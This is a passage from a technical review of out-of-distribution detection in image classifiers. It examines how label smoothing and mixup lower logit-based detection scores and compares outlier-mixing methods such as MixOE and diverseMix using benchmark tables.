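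A lower logit does not by itself harm detection. If training subtracted the same amount from the top logit of every input, the ranking would stay the same. The damage arises because the reduction is uneven. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024), a study of classifiers that decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong, the extra downward push from label smoothing on the top logit is

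$$\beta\,(1 - P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\beta}{k}$$

where $\beta$ is the smoothing strength, $k$ the number of classes and $P_{\text{error}}$ the probability that the prediction is wrong. With $\beta = 0.1$ and ten classes, the push is 0.088 on an input with a 2% chance of error and 0.04 on one with a 50% chance. Smoothing therefore holds back the clearest inputs most. That analysis concerns misclassified ID inputs, and good performance at spotting those does not guarantee good OOD detection. But Xiong and colleagues measured the same imbalance between ID and OOD images: label smoothing and mixup reduced the top logit by a larger percentage on ID images.

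They also prove that such an imbalance lowers the AUROC. Let $s_{\text{ID}}$ and $s_{\text{OOD}}$ be the top logits of an ID and an OOD image under ordinary training, both positive, and let soft labels shrink them by the fractions $r_{\text{ID}}$ and $r_{\text{OOD}}$. The ID image still scores at least as high only if

$$\frac{s_{\text{ID}}}{s_{\text{OOD}}} \ge \frac{1 - r_{\text{OOD}}}{1 - r_{\text{ID}}}$$

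When ID logits shrink more, the right-hand side is greater than 1, and the detector misranks pairs that were only narrowly in the right order.

Take three ID images that the network classifies correctly and three OOD images. Suppose that soft labels shrink all the logits of the ID images by 40% and all those of the OOD images by 10%:

| Image | Top logit, hard labels | Second logit, hard labels | Top logit, soft labels | Second logit, soft labels |
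|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID 1 | 12 | 5 | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| ID 2 | 10 | 4 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| ID 3 | 8 | 3 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| OOD 1 | 7 | 5 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| OOD 2 | 6 | 4 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| OOD 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The order of the logits within each image does not change, so the network still classifies all three ID images correctly. With hard labels, every ID image has a higher top logit than every OOD image, and the AUROC of MLS is 1. With soft labels, ID 2 falls below OOD 1, and ID 3 falls below both OOD 1 and OOD 2. Six of the nine pairs remain in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.67. The three misranked pairs are those in which the ID logit was less than 1.5 (0.9/0.6) times the OOD logit.

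MSP depends on the gaps between logits. If these were the only two classes, the gaps with soft labels would be at least 3.0 for the ID images and at most 1.8 for the OOD images, so MSP would still rank all nine pairs correctly. Stronger shrinkage could make the gaps overlap as well, but a detector that uses the raw size of the logits can fail with less shrinkage.

### Repairing the last layer

Since KNN's performance hardly drops, most of the damage must be in the last layer, which turns features into logits. Xiong and colleagues' method for fixing trained networks, AugDelete, keeps all the earlier layers and retrains only the last one with hard labels on unmixed images. The features have to be computed only once, and 20% to 30% of the training images are enough for the full benefit.

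For ResNet-50, AugDelete restored the AUROC of MLS to its level in the first version and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. But the false positive rate of MLS fell only from 84.8% to 63.1%, still above the first version's 53.0%, and NNGuide recovered only about half of its loss. Some of the harm was evidently in the features, which AugDelete does not change.

AugRevise is a method proposed for networks trained from scratch. It adds a term to the RegMixup loss that keeps the logits of clean images above those of mixed ones, then retrains the last layer. On ImageNet-200 with MLS, AugRevise reached an AUROC of 87.7, compared with 87.0 for both RegMixup and ERM.

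### Why the harm need not carry over to same-class mixing

Two findings suggest that soft labels cause the problem. In the 2019 experiments, blending images while keeping hard labels did not reduce overconfidence, and in the 2025 experiments, label smoothing damaged logit-based detection without changing the images. Same-class mixup keeps its labels hard, so its loss sets no finite limit on the gap between logits and doesn't train the network to be less confident on clear images. The results against ordinary mixup are therefore not direct evidence against the same-class mixing that Ravikumar and colleagues used.

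The same reasoning removes the main argument for same-class mixing, which is better calibration. If mixup improves calibration because its labels are soft, there is no reason to expect the same benefit from same-class mixing, which leaves the labels hard.

Augmentations that keep hard labels can also harm OOD detection. In OpenOOD v1.5, StyleAugment, which changes an image's texture and keeps its label, lowered the near-OOD AUROC of MSP on ImageNet-200 from 83.3 to 81.0. Ravikumar and colleagues trained all their networks with hard labels, so soft labels cannot explain ODIN's poorer results on CIFAR-100. None of these studies trained the same network with cross-class mixing, same-class mixing, and cross-class mixing with hard labels, and then compared the top logits on ID and OOD images. That comparison would show how much of the harm each component causes.

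### Mixup-type training on current benchmarks

Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared ERM with six augmentation methods, including RegMixup but not ordinary mixup. RegMixup's rank depended on the detector. On ImageNet-200, it ranked first of the seven methods with MSP and last with ASH, for both near and far OOD data. Its AUROC on near-OOD data was 0.8 points higher than ERM's with MSP and 3.0 points lower with ASH. On the full ImageNet, RegMixup raised AUROC by about one point with MSP and changed it by less than half a point with ASH.

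ASH performed best on ImageNet when combined with AugMix, which blends an image with altered copies of itself and keeps its label. AugMix raised the near-OOD AUROC from 78.2 to 82.2, the highest in the benchmark at the time.

The benchmark also has a harder version, in which the ID test set includes corrupted, redrawn and newly collected images of the known classes. The detector should accept these images. RegMixup again gained about half a point with MSP. With SHE, a detector that compares features with stored patterns for each class, it gained 3.5 points on near-OOD data and lost 1.8 on far-OOD data.

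Xiong and colleagues compared several training methods under the same protocol. The table gives AUROCs averaged over near and far OOD data. The ERM values for MSP were calculated from the OpenOOD v1.5 results. LogitNorm trains with logit vectors of fixed length.

| Training | Score | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | MSP | 79.0 | 86.7 | 80.6 |
| ERM | MLS | 80.4 | 87.0 | 83.0 |
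| RegMixup | MSP | 79.9 | 87.5 | 81.7 |
| LogitNorm | MSP | 80.0 | 87.9 | 83.1 |
| AugRevise | MSP | 82.5 | 87.9 | 84.8 |

RegMixup beats ERM by about a point when both use MSP. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, though, switching the ERM network's score from MSP to MLS gives a larger gain and requires no retraining. AugRevise leads or ties for the lead on all three datasets, but this version also uses random erasing and TrivialAugment, so its results are only partly due to mixing.

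Later tests confirm that the choice of detector matters as much as the training. *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports that ResNet-50s trained with mixup, CutMix (which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels) or the second torchvision recipe had a narrower range of top logits and more overlap between ID and OOD images. Across all 56 networks, detection tended to improve with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of the standard ResNet-50, and then declined slightly (rank correlation −0.08). The decline was steep for SCALE and ReAct, which rescale or clip activations, and negligible for GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers. The combination of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. For networks trained with heavy augmentation, the paper recommends detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN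 and GRAM.

*Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) reports the same division. Training with mixup lowered the AUROC of MSP by 3.6%, of ODIN by 21.0%, and of the energy score, a smooth version of the maximum logit, by 15.3%. It raised the AUROC of KNN by 2.5% and that of the paper's own detector, which works with directions on a unit sphere, by 6.4%. The 6.4% figure comes from the detector's developers, but the results for the older detectors fit the logit explanation, since the energy score depends on the size of the logits and KNN does not use them.

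Modified versions of mixup can also help at a larger scale. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines a large pretrained model with Dynamic-$\beta$ Mixup, which varies the Beta distribution of the mixing weight and adds a regularisation term. On ImageNet, this variant reduced the false positive rate at 95% true positives by 5.4 points, and the complete method reached 17.0%. The rate was 25.0% without the varying distribution and 30.4% without the regularisation term, so much of the benefit depended on these additions to ordinary mixup.

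## Mixed images used as outliers

Mixup trains the network to label an equal blend of a cat photograph and a dog photograph as half cat and half dog. Several later methods instead use blended images as OOD examples, so the same blend would count as neither. These methods apply a vicinal distribution to the OOD term of a detector's risk, whereas Mixup changes only how the learner estimates the ID term.

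For a network with ten classes, the possible targets for the blend are:

| Label | Cat | Dog | Each of the other eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Complementary ("not cat, not dog") | 0 | 0 | Unspecified |

### Both classes or neither

Real data can't show which label is right for mixed images, because double exposures are rare in both ID and OOD data. The label matters mainly because it affects the detector's output on other images that produce similar features.

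A blend of two ID images could be labelled ID or OOD, depending on where OOD inputs are assumed to occur, and Garov and Chaudhuri's results include an assumption that supports each label. If the ID support is convex, a detector should accept the blend. If a gap of $\tau = 5$ separates ID from OOD data, their detector rejects an equal blend of two training images 20 units apart, unless another training image is nearby.

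Both mixup and uniform labels train a model to be less confident on a blend than on a clear photograph, which is what an MSP detector needs. For an equal blend of two classes out of ten, the target confidence is 0.5 with the mixup label and 0.1 with the uniform label. Models often give blurred or unusual ID photographs a confidence of about 0.5 but rarely 0.1, so the uniform label separates blends from ID photographs more clearly. If there are only two classes, such as cat and dog, the two labels are the same for an equal blend.

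The disagreement is greatest when the weights are uneven. Treating a blend that is 90% cat as an outlier would train the network to reject an image that most people would still recognise as a cat. A method that uses blends as outliers therefore has to avoid such images or soften their labels.

### Rejecting the classes in a blend

Zhao, Cao and Lin (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data*, avoid uneven blends by averaging many images. They start from a trained classifier and fine-tune it as follows:

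1. Take a training image and nine others at random.
2. Average the ten images pixel by pixel.
3. Pick one of the classes in the blend at random. This is the complementary label, a class to which the blend is assumed not to belong.
4. Train the network to give that class a low probability.

For a clean image $x$ of class $y$ and a blend $\tilde{x}$ with complementary label $c$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log p_y(x) - \log\big(1 - p_c(\tilde{x})\big)$$

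The second term is 0.11 when the network gives class $c$ a probability of 0.1, and 2.3 when it gives 0.9. Each batch is half clean images and half blends.

This loss does not directly require low confidence. For a blend of a cat and a dog, the loss is zero if the network is certain that the image shows a truck, and MSP would then accept the blend. Low confidence is best only when the network cannot tell which classes went into the blend. Every class is then equally likely to be the complementary label, so the average loss is lowest when the output is uniform. Averaging ten images probably helps for this reason, since it makes the original images hard to recognise.

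Zhao and colleagues prove a theorem to show that some class is nearly always missing from the blend, so the network can assign that class the probability it takes from the others. The theorem states that up to 1,000 randomly chosen images are very unlikely to cover all the classes. Its proof lists the possible combinations of group sizes when the images are sorted by class, and treats each combination as equally likely. Ten images have 42 such combinations, so the proof gives a probability of 1/42 that all ten belong to one class, whereas the real probability with ten equally common classes is one in a billion.

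If images are drawn at random, the chance that they cover all ten classes is 0.04% with ten images, 21% with 20 and 95% with 50. With 1,000 images it is practically certain, so the theorem is false for a balanced ten-class dataset. The experiments are largely unaffected because they mostly use ten images. Full coverage would also do little harm, because the best output for a blend that contains every class is still uniform.

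Fine-tuning an 18-layer ResNet in this way improved all six detectors tested, including MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance, on each of three ID datasets. AUROC, averaged over eight OOD datasets, rose by 2.6 to 5.8 points. With MSP, it rose from 78.7 to 82.4 for CIFAR-10 and from 92.7 to 95.8 for SVHN.

The CIFAR-10 figures are hard to interpret because the eight OOD datasets include collections of dog breeds, pet cats and dogs, and bird species, all animals that CIFAR-10 also has classes for. If a network confidently classifies a dog in one of these photographs as a dog, it is correct, but the test counts this as a detection error. The SVHN figures do not have this problem because the SVHN network classifies house numbers.

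In a separate comparison for CIFAR-10, the method scored 98.2 on SVHN and 89.8 on CIFAR-100, higher than seven other methods on both. One of these was outlier exposure, but its outliers were ID images with added noise, which Hendrycks and colleagues had already found ineffective. The comparison also lacks an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100, a plain CIFAR-10 network scored 88.6 in Pinto and colleagues' tests and 89.6 in Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests. These networks had a different architecture, but their scores suggest that the method improves little on an ordinary classifier for near-OOD data.

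Other experiments varied the blends and their labels. Detection improved as the number of images per blend rose from 1 to 20, with little further gain near 20. Blends of five still looked like the images they were made from, while blends of ten did not. The label "neither" therefore worked best for blends in which nobody could see a cat or a dog. The experiments did not include blends of two.

Replacing the complementary labels with ordinary, smoothed or random ones reduced the AUROC on CIFAR-10 by about 1%, so the choice of label seems to explain only a small part of the 3.7-point gain. Some of the rest could come from the extra training itself. Fine-tuning a network on clean images alone for the same length of time would have tested this.

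All the blends lie inside the convex hull of the training data, although Zhao and colleagues describe them as exploring the region outside the data. Averaging ten independent images leaves a tenth of the pixel variance, so the contrast falls to about 32% of normal. A network could learn to recognise blends by their low contrast, much as it can recognise noise by its roughness. This cue would not help it detect an unfamiliar animal photographed at normal contrast.

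### Fading images into real outliers

A blend of an ID image with a real outlier can lie anywhere between the two. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) introduces MixOE, which uses such blends for fine-grained tasks, where even the known classes look alike. For example, a classifier of bird species should reject a species it has not learned.

An ID image $x$ with label $y$ and an outlier $z$ give the blend and label

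$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda) z, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{U}$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution over the $k$ known classes. The target confidence is $\lambda + (1-\lambda)/k$. As a photograph of a sparrow fades into one of a bicycle, it falls steadily from 1 to $1/k$. In ordinary mixup, the larger of the two labels is never below 0.5. A second version of MixOE uses CutMix instead of linear blending.

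The loss is the cross-entropy on clean images plus $\beta$ times the cross-entropy on blends. If $\lambda$ is always 0, this is outlier exposure. The soft label also avoids the problem with uneven blends, because an image that is 90% sparrow keeps a label of at least 0.9 for sparrow.

Zhang and colleagues tested on datasets of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds, keeping between 90 and 200 classes of each as ID. The remaining classes served as near-OOD data, and the other three datasets as far-OOD data. They took the training outliers from a large collection of web images, after removing 491,000 pictures related to the four subjects. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for ten epochs and repeated everything with three random divisions of the classes.

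The table gives the percentage of OOD images that each network rejects when it accepts 95% of ID images, averaged over the three divisions. This is 100 minus the false positive rate used elsewhere, so higher is better.

| OOD test images | MSP, ordinary training | Outlier exposure | CutMix between known classes | MixOE, linear | MixOE, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen aircraft | 21.4 | 20.1 | 24.9 | 27.5 | 29.5 |
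| Unseen cars | 56.1 | 52.5 | 65.2 | 63.0 | 68.9 |
| Unseen butterflies | 32.8 | 31.0 | 35.2 | 38.5 | 40.2 |
| Unseen birds | 22.4 | 21.4 | 24.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Mean, unseen classes | 33.2 | 31.3 | 37.5 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| Mean, other subjects | 79.0 | 97.5 | 73.1 | 93.0 | 96.3 |

Outlier exposure nearly solves the far-OOD task but makes the near-OOD task slightly harder. MixOE improves results on both, though its best version still accepts almost three quarters of the unseen birds as known. To explain the difference, Zhang and colleagues projected the features of an ordinary network onto a plane. The web images surrounded the far-OOD images but did not reach the broad area near the known classes where many near-OOD images lay, while the blended images covered both regions.

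However, about half of the near-OOD gain does not depend on outliers. CutMix between known classes raises the mean from 33.2% to 37.5%, while MixOE with CutMix raises it to 41.3%. The known-class version keeps the loss on clean images, as RegMixup does, which may be why it avoids the harm that ordinary mixup did to near-OOD detection on CIFAR. But it lowers the rejection rate for other subjects, where real outliers evidently account for most of the gain.

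MixOE also raised classification accuracy, by an average of 0.9 points with linear mixing and 1.1 with CutMix over the four datasets, while outlier exposure lowered it by 0.3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that blends close to an ID image act as extra training data, which is useful when a class has only tens of photographs.

Whichever label is better for mixed images, using both in the same region of feature space can be worse than using neither. One experiment combined ordinary mixing between known classes with outlier exposure. Accuracy fell by as much as 10%, and the rejection rate on unseen classes was up to 20% worse than MSP's. Some blends of two known classes overlapped with the web images in feature space, so similar inputs had different training targets, one split between two classes and the other uniform.

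### Mixing outliers with one another

In 2020, Ravikumar and colleagues mixed the outliers for their extra class with one another, but never tested this step alone. Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) provide a theory and a test of it in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*. Their method, diverseMix, leaves ID images unmixed and blends pairs of outliers, so pictures of a bicycle and a mushroom give a third outlier.

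The theory concerns detectors that simply answer "ID" or "OOD". Let $\mathcal{H}_{\text{aux}}$ be the set of detectors that make the fewest errors on ID data and the training outliers, and let $h^*$ be a best possible detector for the ID and OOD data at test time. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over $n$ training examples, the error of a detector $h$ satisfies

$$\text{error}(h) \le \underbrace{\hat{\epsilon}(h)}_{\text{training error}} + \underbrace{\epsilon(h, h_{\text{aux}})}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\sup_{h' \in \mathcal{H}_{\text{aux}}} \epsilon(h', h^*)}_{\text{distribution shift}} + \mathcal{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} + \beta$$

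Here $\epsilon(h', h^*)$ is the share of test inputs on which the two detectors disagree, $\mathcal{R}$ measures the complexity of the function class, and $\beta$ is four times the lowest error that any detector in the class can achieve. The reducible term compares $h$ with a detector $h_{\text{aux}}$ from the set, and good training brings it close to zero.

The distribution-shift term remains even if training goes perfectly. Suppose half the test inputs are OOD and come from four equally common groups, but the training outliers cover only one group. A detector can make no errors in training and still accept inputs from the other three groups, so the term can be as large as $0.5 \times 0.75$, or 0.375. Adding outliers from a second group lowers that maximum to 0.25. Yao and colleagues conclude that using outliers from more classes reduces the bound or leaves it unchanged.

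To apply this to mixing, they assume that a blend of two outliers with different meanings belongs to neither original class if both weights are large enough. Such blends then count as new kinds of outlier, and training on them cannot raise the bound.

This guarantee is limited because it compares upper bounds, and the actual error could rise while the bound falls. The distribution-shift term also decreases only if the blends cover regions where test inputs occur, so it may not change if no OOD test input resembles a blend of two images. The blends must also stay outside the ID data, which the assumption does not ensure. For example, if two outliers are at 0 and 2 and an ID class is at 1, an equal blend of the outliers falls on the ID class. Random photographs of objects should rarely average to a photograph of a known class, though, so labelling a blend "neither" is easier to defend for outliers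 than for a cat and a dog.

The practical method also chooses the mixing weights adaptively. It scores both outliers with the current network, and the one that looks more in-distribution gets more weight. For scores $S_i$ and $S_j$ and a temperature $T$,

$$\lambda \sim \text{Beta}(s_i \alpha,\, s_j \alpha), \qquad s_i = \frac{e^{S_i/T}}{e^{S_i/T} + e^{S_j/T}}, \qquad s_j = 1 - s_i$$

The average weight of image $i$ is $s_i$. If two outliers score 5 and 3 and $T = 1$, the first has an average weight of 0.88. Training therefore focuses on outliers that the network does not yet reject. The main version trains on the energy score. It penalises ID images that score below one margin and outliers that score above another, so a blend needs no class label.

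Yao and colleagues compared several ways of altering the outliers, which came from a shrunken version of ImageNet. These results are averages over six OOD datasets:

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.43 | 98.80 | 16.30 | 96.87 |
| With Gaussian noise | 6.69 | 98.64 | 19.94 | 95.69 |
| CutMix between outliers | 5.76 | 98.79 | 15.95 | 97.06 |
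| Mixup between outliers | 4.00 | 99.02 | 12.56 | 97.42 |
| diverseMix | 1.92 | 99.42 | 8.51 | 98.24 |

Plain mixup between outliers helps, which supports that part of Ravikumar and colleagues' design. On CIFAR-100 it lowers the false positive rate by 3.7 points, and the adaptive weights lower it by another 4.1. CutMix also combines two meanings in one image but has little effect, so a change of meaning is evidently not enough. Gaussian noise makes detection worse on both datasets, whereas it improved detection on LSUN in the 2020 experiments. The outliers in those experiments came from only two datasets, so noise may have added useful variety.

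Another experiment supports the emphasis on variety. Using fewer outlier images from the same 1,000 categories hardly affected detection on CIFAR-100, but using fewer categories while keeping the number of images fixed made every method worse. Hendrycks and colleagues had found a similar effect with very few classes.

### Mixing logits instead of pixels

Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from MixOE but mix the network's outputs. They feed an ID image $x$ and an outlier $z$ through the network separately and average the logits:

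$$\tilde{f} = \lambda f(x) + (1-\lambda) f(z)$$

The loss compares $\tilde{f}$ with the same soft label $\tilde{y}$ as in MixOE. They argue that classes are easier to tell apart in logits than in pixels, so mixing logits should give a smoother transition from ID to OOD.

By itself, logit mixing changes the network's outputs only for the two original images and does not train it on anything between them. Suppose there are ten classes, the outlier's logits are all 0, and the ID image's top logit is $g$ above the others. The mixed logits then have a gap of $\lambda g$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the target is 0.55 for the right class and 0.05 for each other class, so the ideal gap is $\ln 11$, or 2.4, and $g$ should be 4.8. At $\lambda = 0.9$, $g$ should be 5.0. A gap of 5 corresponds to a confidence of 94% on the clean image, whereas the ordinary loss on clean images always falls as the gap grows.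 Logit mixing therefore mainly limits the network's confidence on ID images, and guarantees nothing about images that resemble them.

A second term supplies the missing constraint. It penalises the distance between the mixed logits and the logits of the mixed image:

$$\ell_{\text{sim}} = \big\| \tilde{f} - f(\tilde{x}) \big\|_2$$

If the network responds to a sparrow with logits of 8 and 0 and to a bicycle with 0 and 0, its response to an equal blend should be close to 4 and 0. This term can accompany ordinary MixOE as well, and Shinohara and colleagues tested all four combinations. With $\alpha = 1$, the AUROCs (×100), with classification accuracy in brackets, were:

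| ID data | MixOE | MixOE with consistency | Logit mixing | Logit mixing with consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 99.32 (84.9%) | 99.82 (79.6%) | 97.57 (82.8%) | 99.84 (81.5%) |
| Aircraft | 99.45 (88.7%) | 99.94 (89.2%) | 98.47 (85.8%) | 99.98 (89.2%) |
| Butterflies | 99.54 (88.5%) | 99.43 (87.6%) | 99.20 (89.1%) | 99.53 (87.6%) |

Logit mixing alone is worse than MixOE on all three datasets. When both methods use the consistency term, they differ by at most 0.1 points, so the improvement comes from the term, not from where the mixing happens. However, the term lowered MixOE's accuracy on birds by more than five points.

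Shinohara and colleagues describe the OOD test images as held-out classes of birds, aircraft and butterflies, but the scores look far too high for that. In the original MixOE experiments, linear mixing scored between 77.8 and 89.5 on such classes. The 2025 study may have used the MixOE validation images instead. Each of its published accuracies equals a whole number of correct images out of 800, 576 or 768, which are the sizes of the validation sets for the first class division in the MixOE experiments, cut to complete batches of 32. The OOD validation images in those experiments were web outliers of the same kind as in training. If the 2025 study used them too, its AUROCs measure how well the networks recognise a familiar kind of outlier and are not evidence about held-out classes.

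### Near-OOD detection and the choice of outliers

The four methods differ in what data they need and where they put their virtual examples:

| Method | Real outliers needed? | Location of the virtual examples | Gain on near-OOD data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary labels | No | Inside the hull of the ID data, towards its mean | Uncertain, without a plain baseline |
| MixOE | Yes | Between ID images and outliers | Yes on fine-grained classes, small on ImageNet-200 |
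| diverseMix | Yes | Between outliers | Yes over ordinary training, but not over outlier exposure |
| Logit mixing | Yes | In the logits only; the consistency term adds MixOE's blends | Unclear which OOD images were tested |

Only Yao and colleagues have directly compared two of these methods. They trained networks on ImageNet-200 and used the other 800 ImageNet classes as outliers.

| Training | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Accuracy |
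|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 82.75 | 88.81 | 85.81% |
| Outlier exposure | 86.86 | 90.51 | 85.52% |
| Energy training with outliers | 85.95 | 89.73 | 84.94% |
| MixOE | 83.42 | 90.62 | 86.35% |
| diverseMix | 86.36 | 91.35 | 85.95% |

Unmixed outlier exposure performed best on near-OOD data. MixOE scored 3.4 points lower, barely above a network that never trained on outliers, which reverses the fine-grained results. MixOE also scored below outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 (97.2 against 98.3) and CIFAR-100 (92.9 against 94.9). MixOE kept its advantage in classification, with the highest accuracy of the five on ImageNet-200.

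The choice of outliers could explain the reversal. In the fine-grained tests, the web collection contained no birds, so only mixing could produce outliers that resembled them. The other 800 ImageNet classes already include close relatives of the 200 known classes, photographed in the same style. Unmixed outlier exposure trains the network to reject these relatives outright. MixOE mixes them with known images and raises the target confidence, so it trains the network less strongly to reject them.

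The fairest baseline for diverseMix is energy training with unmixed outliers, since diverseMix's main version uses the same loss. Mixing and adaptive weighting add 0.4 points on near-OOD data and 1.6 on far-OOD data. Yao and colleagues suggest that the blended outliers may resemble far-OOD data more. Blending a bicycle with a mushroom creates a new kind of outlier, but it is no closer to a near-OOD image such as an unfamiliar breed of dog.
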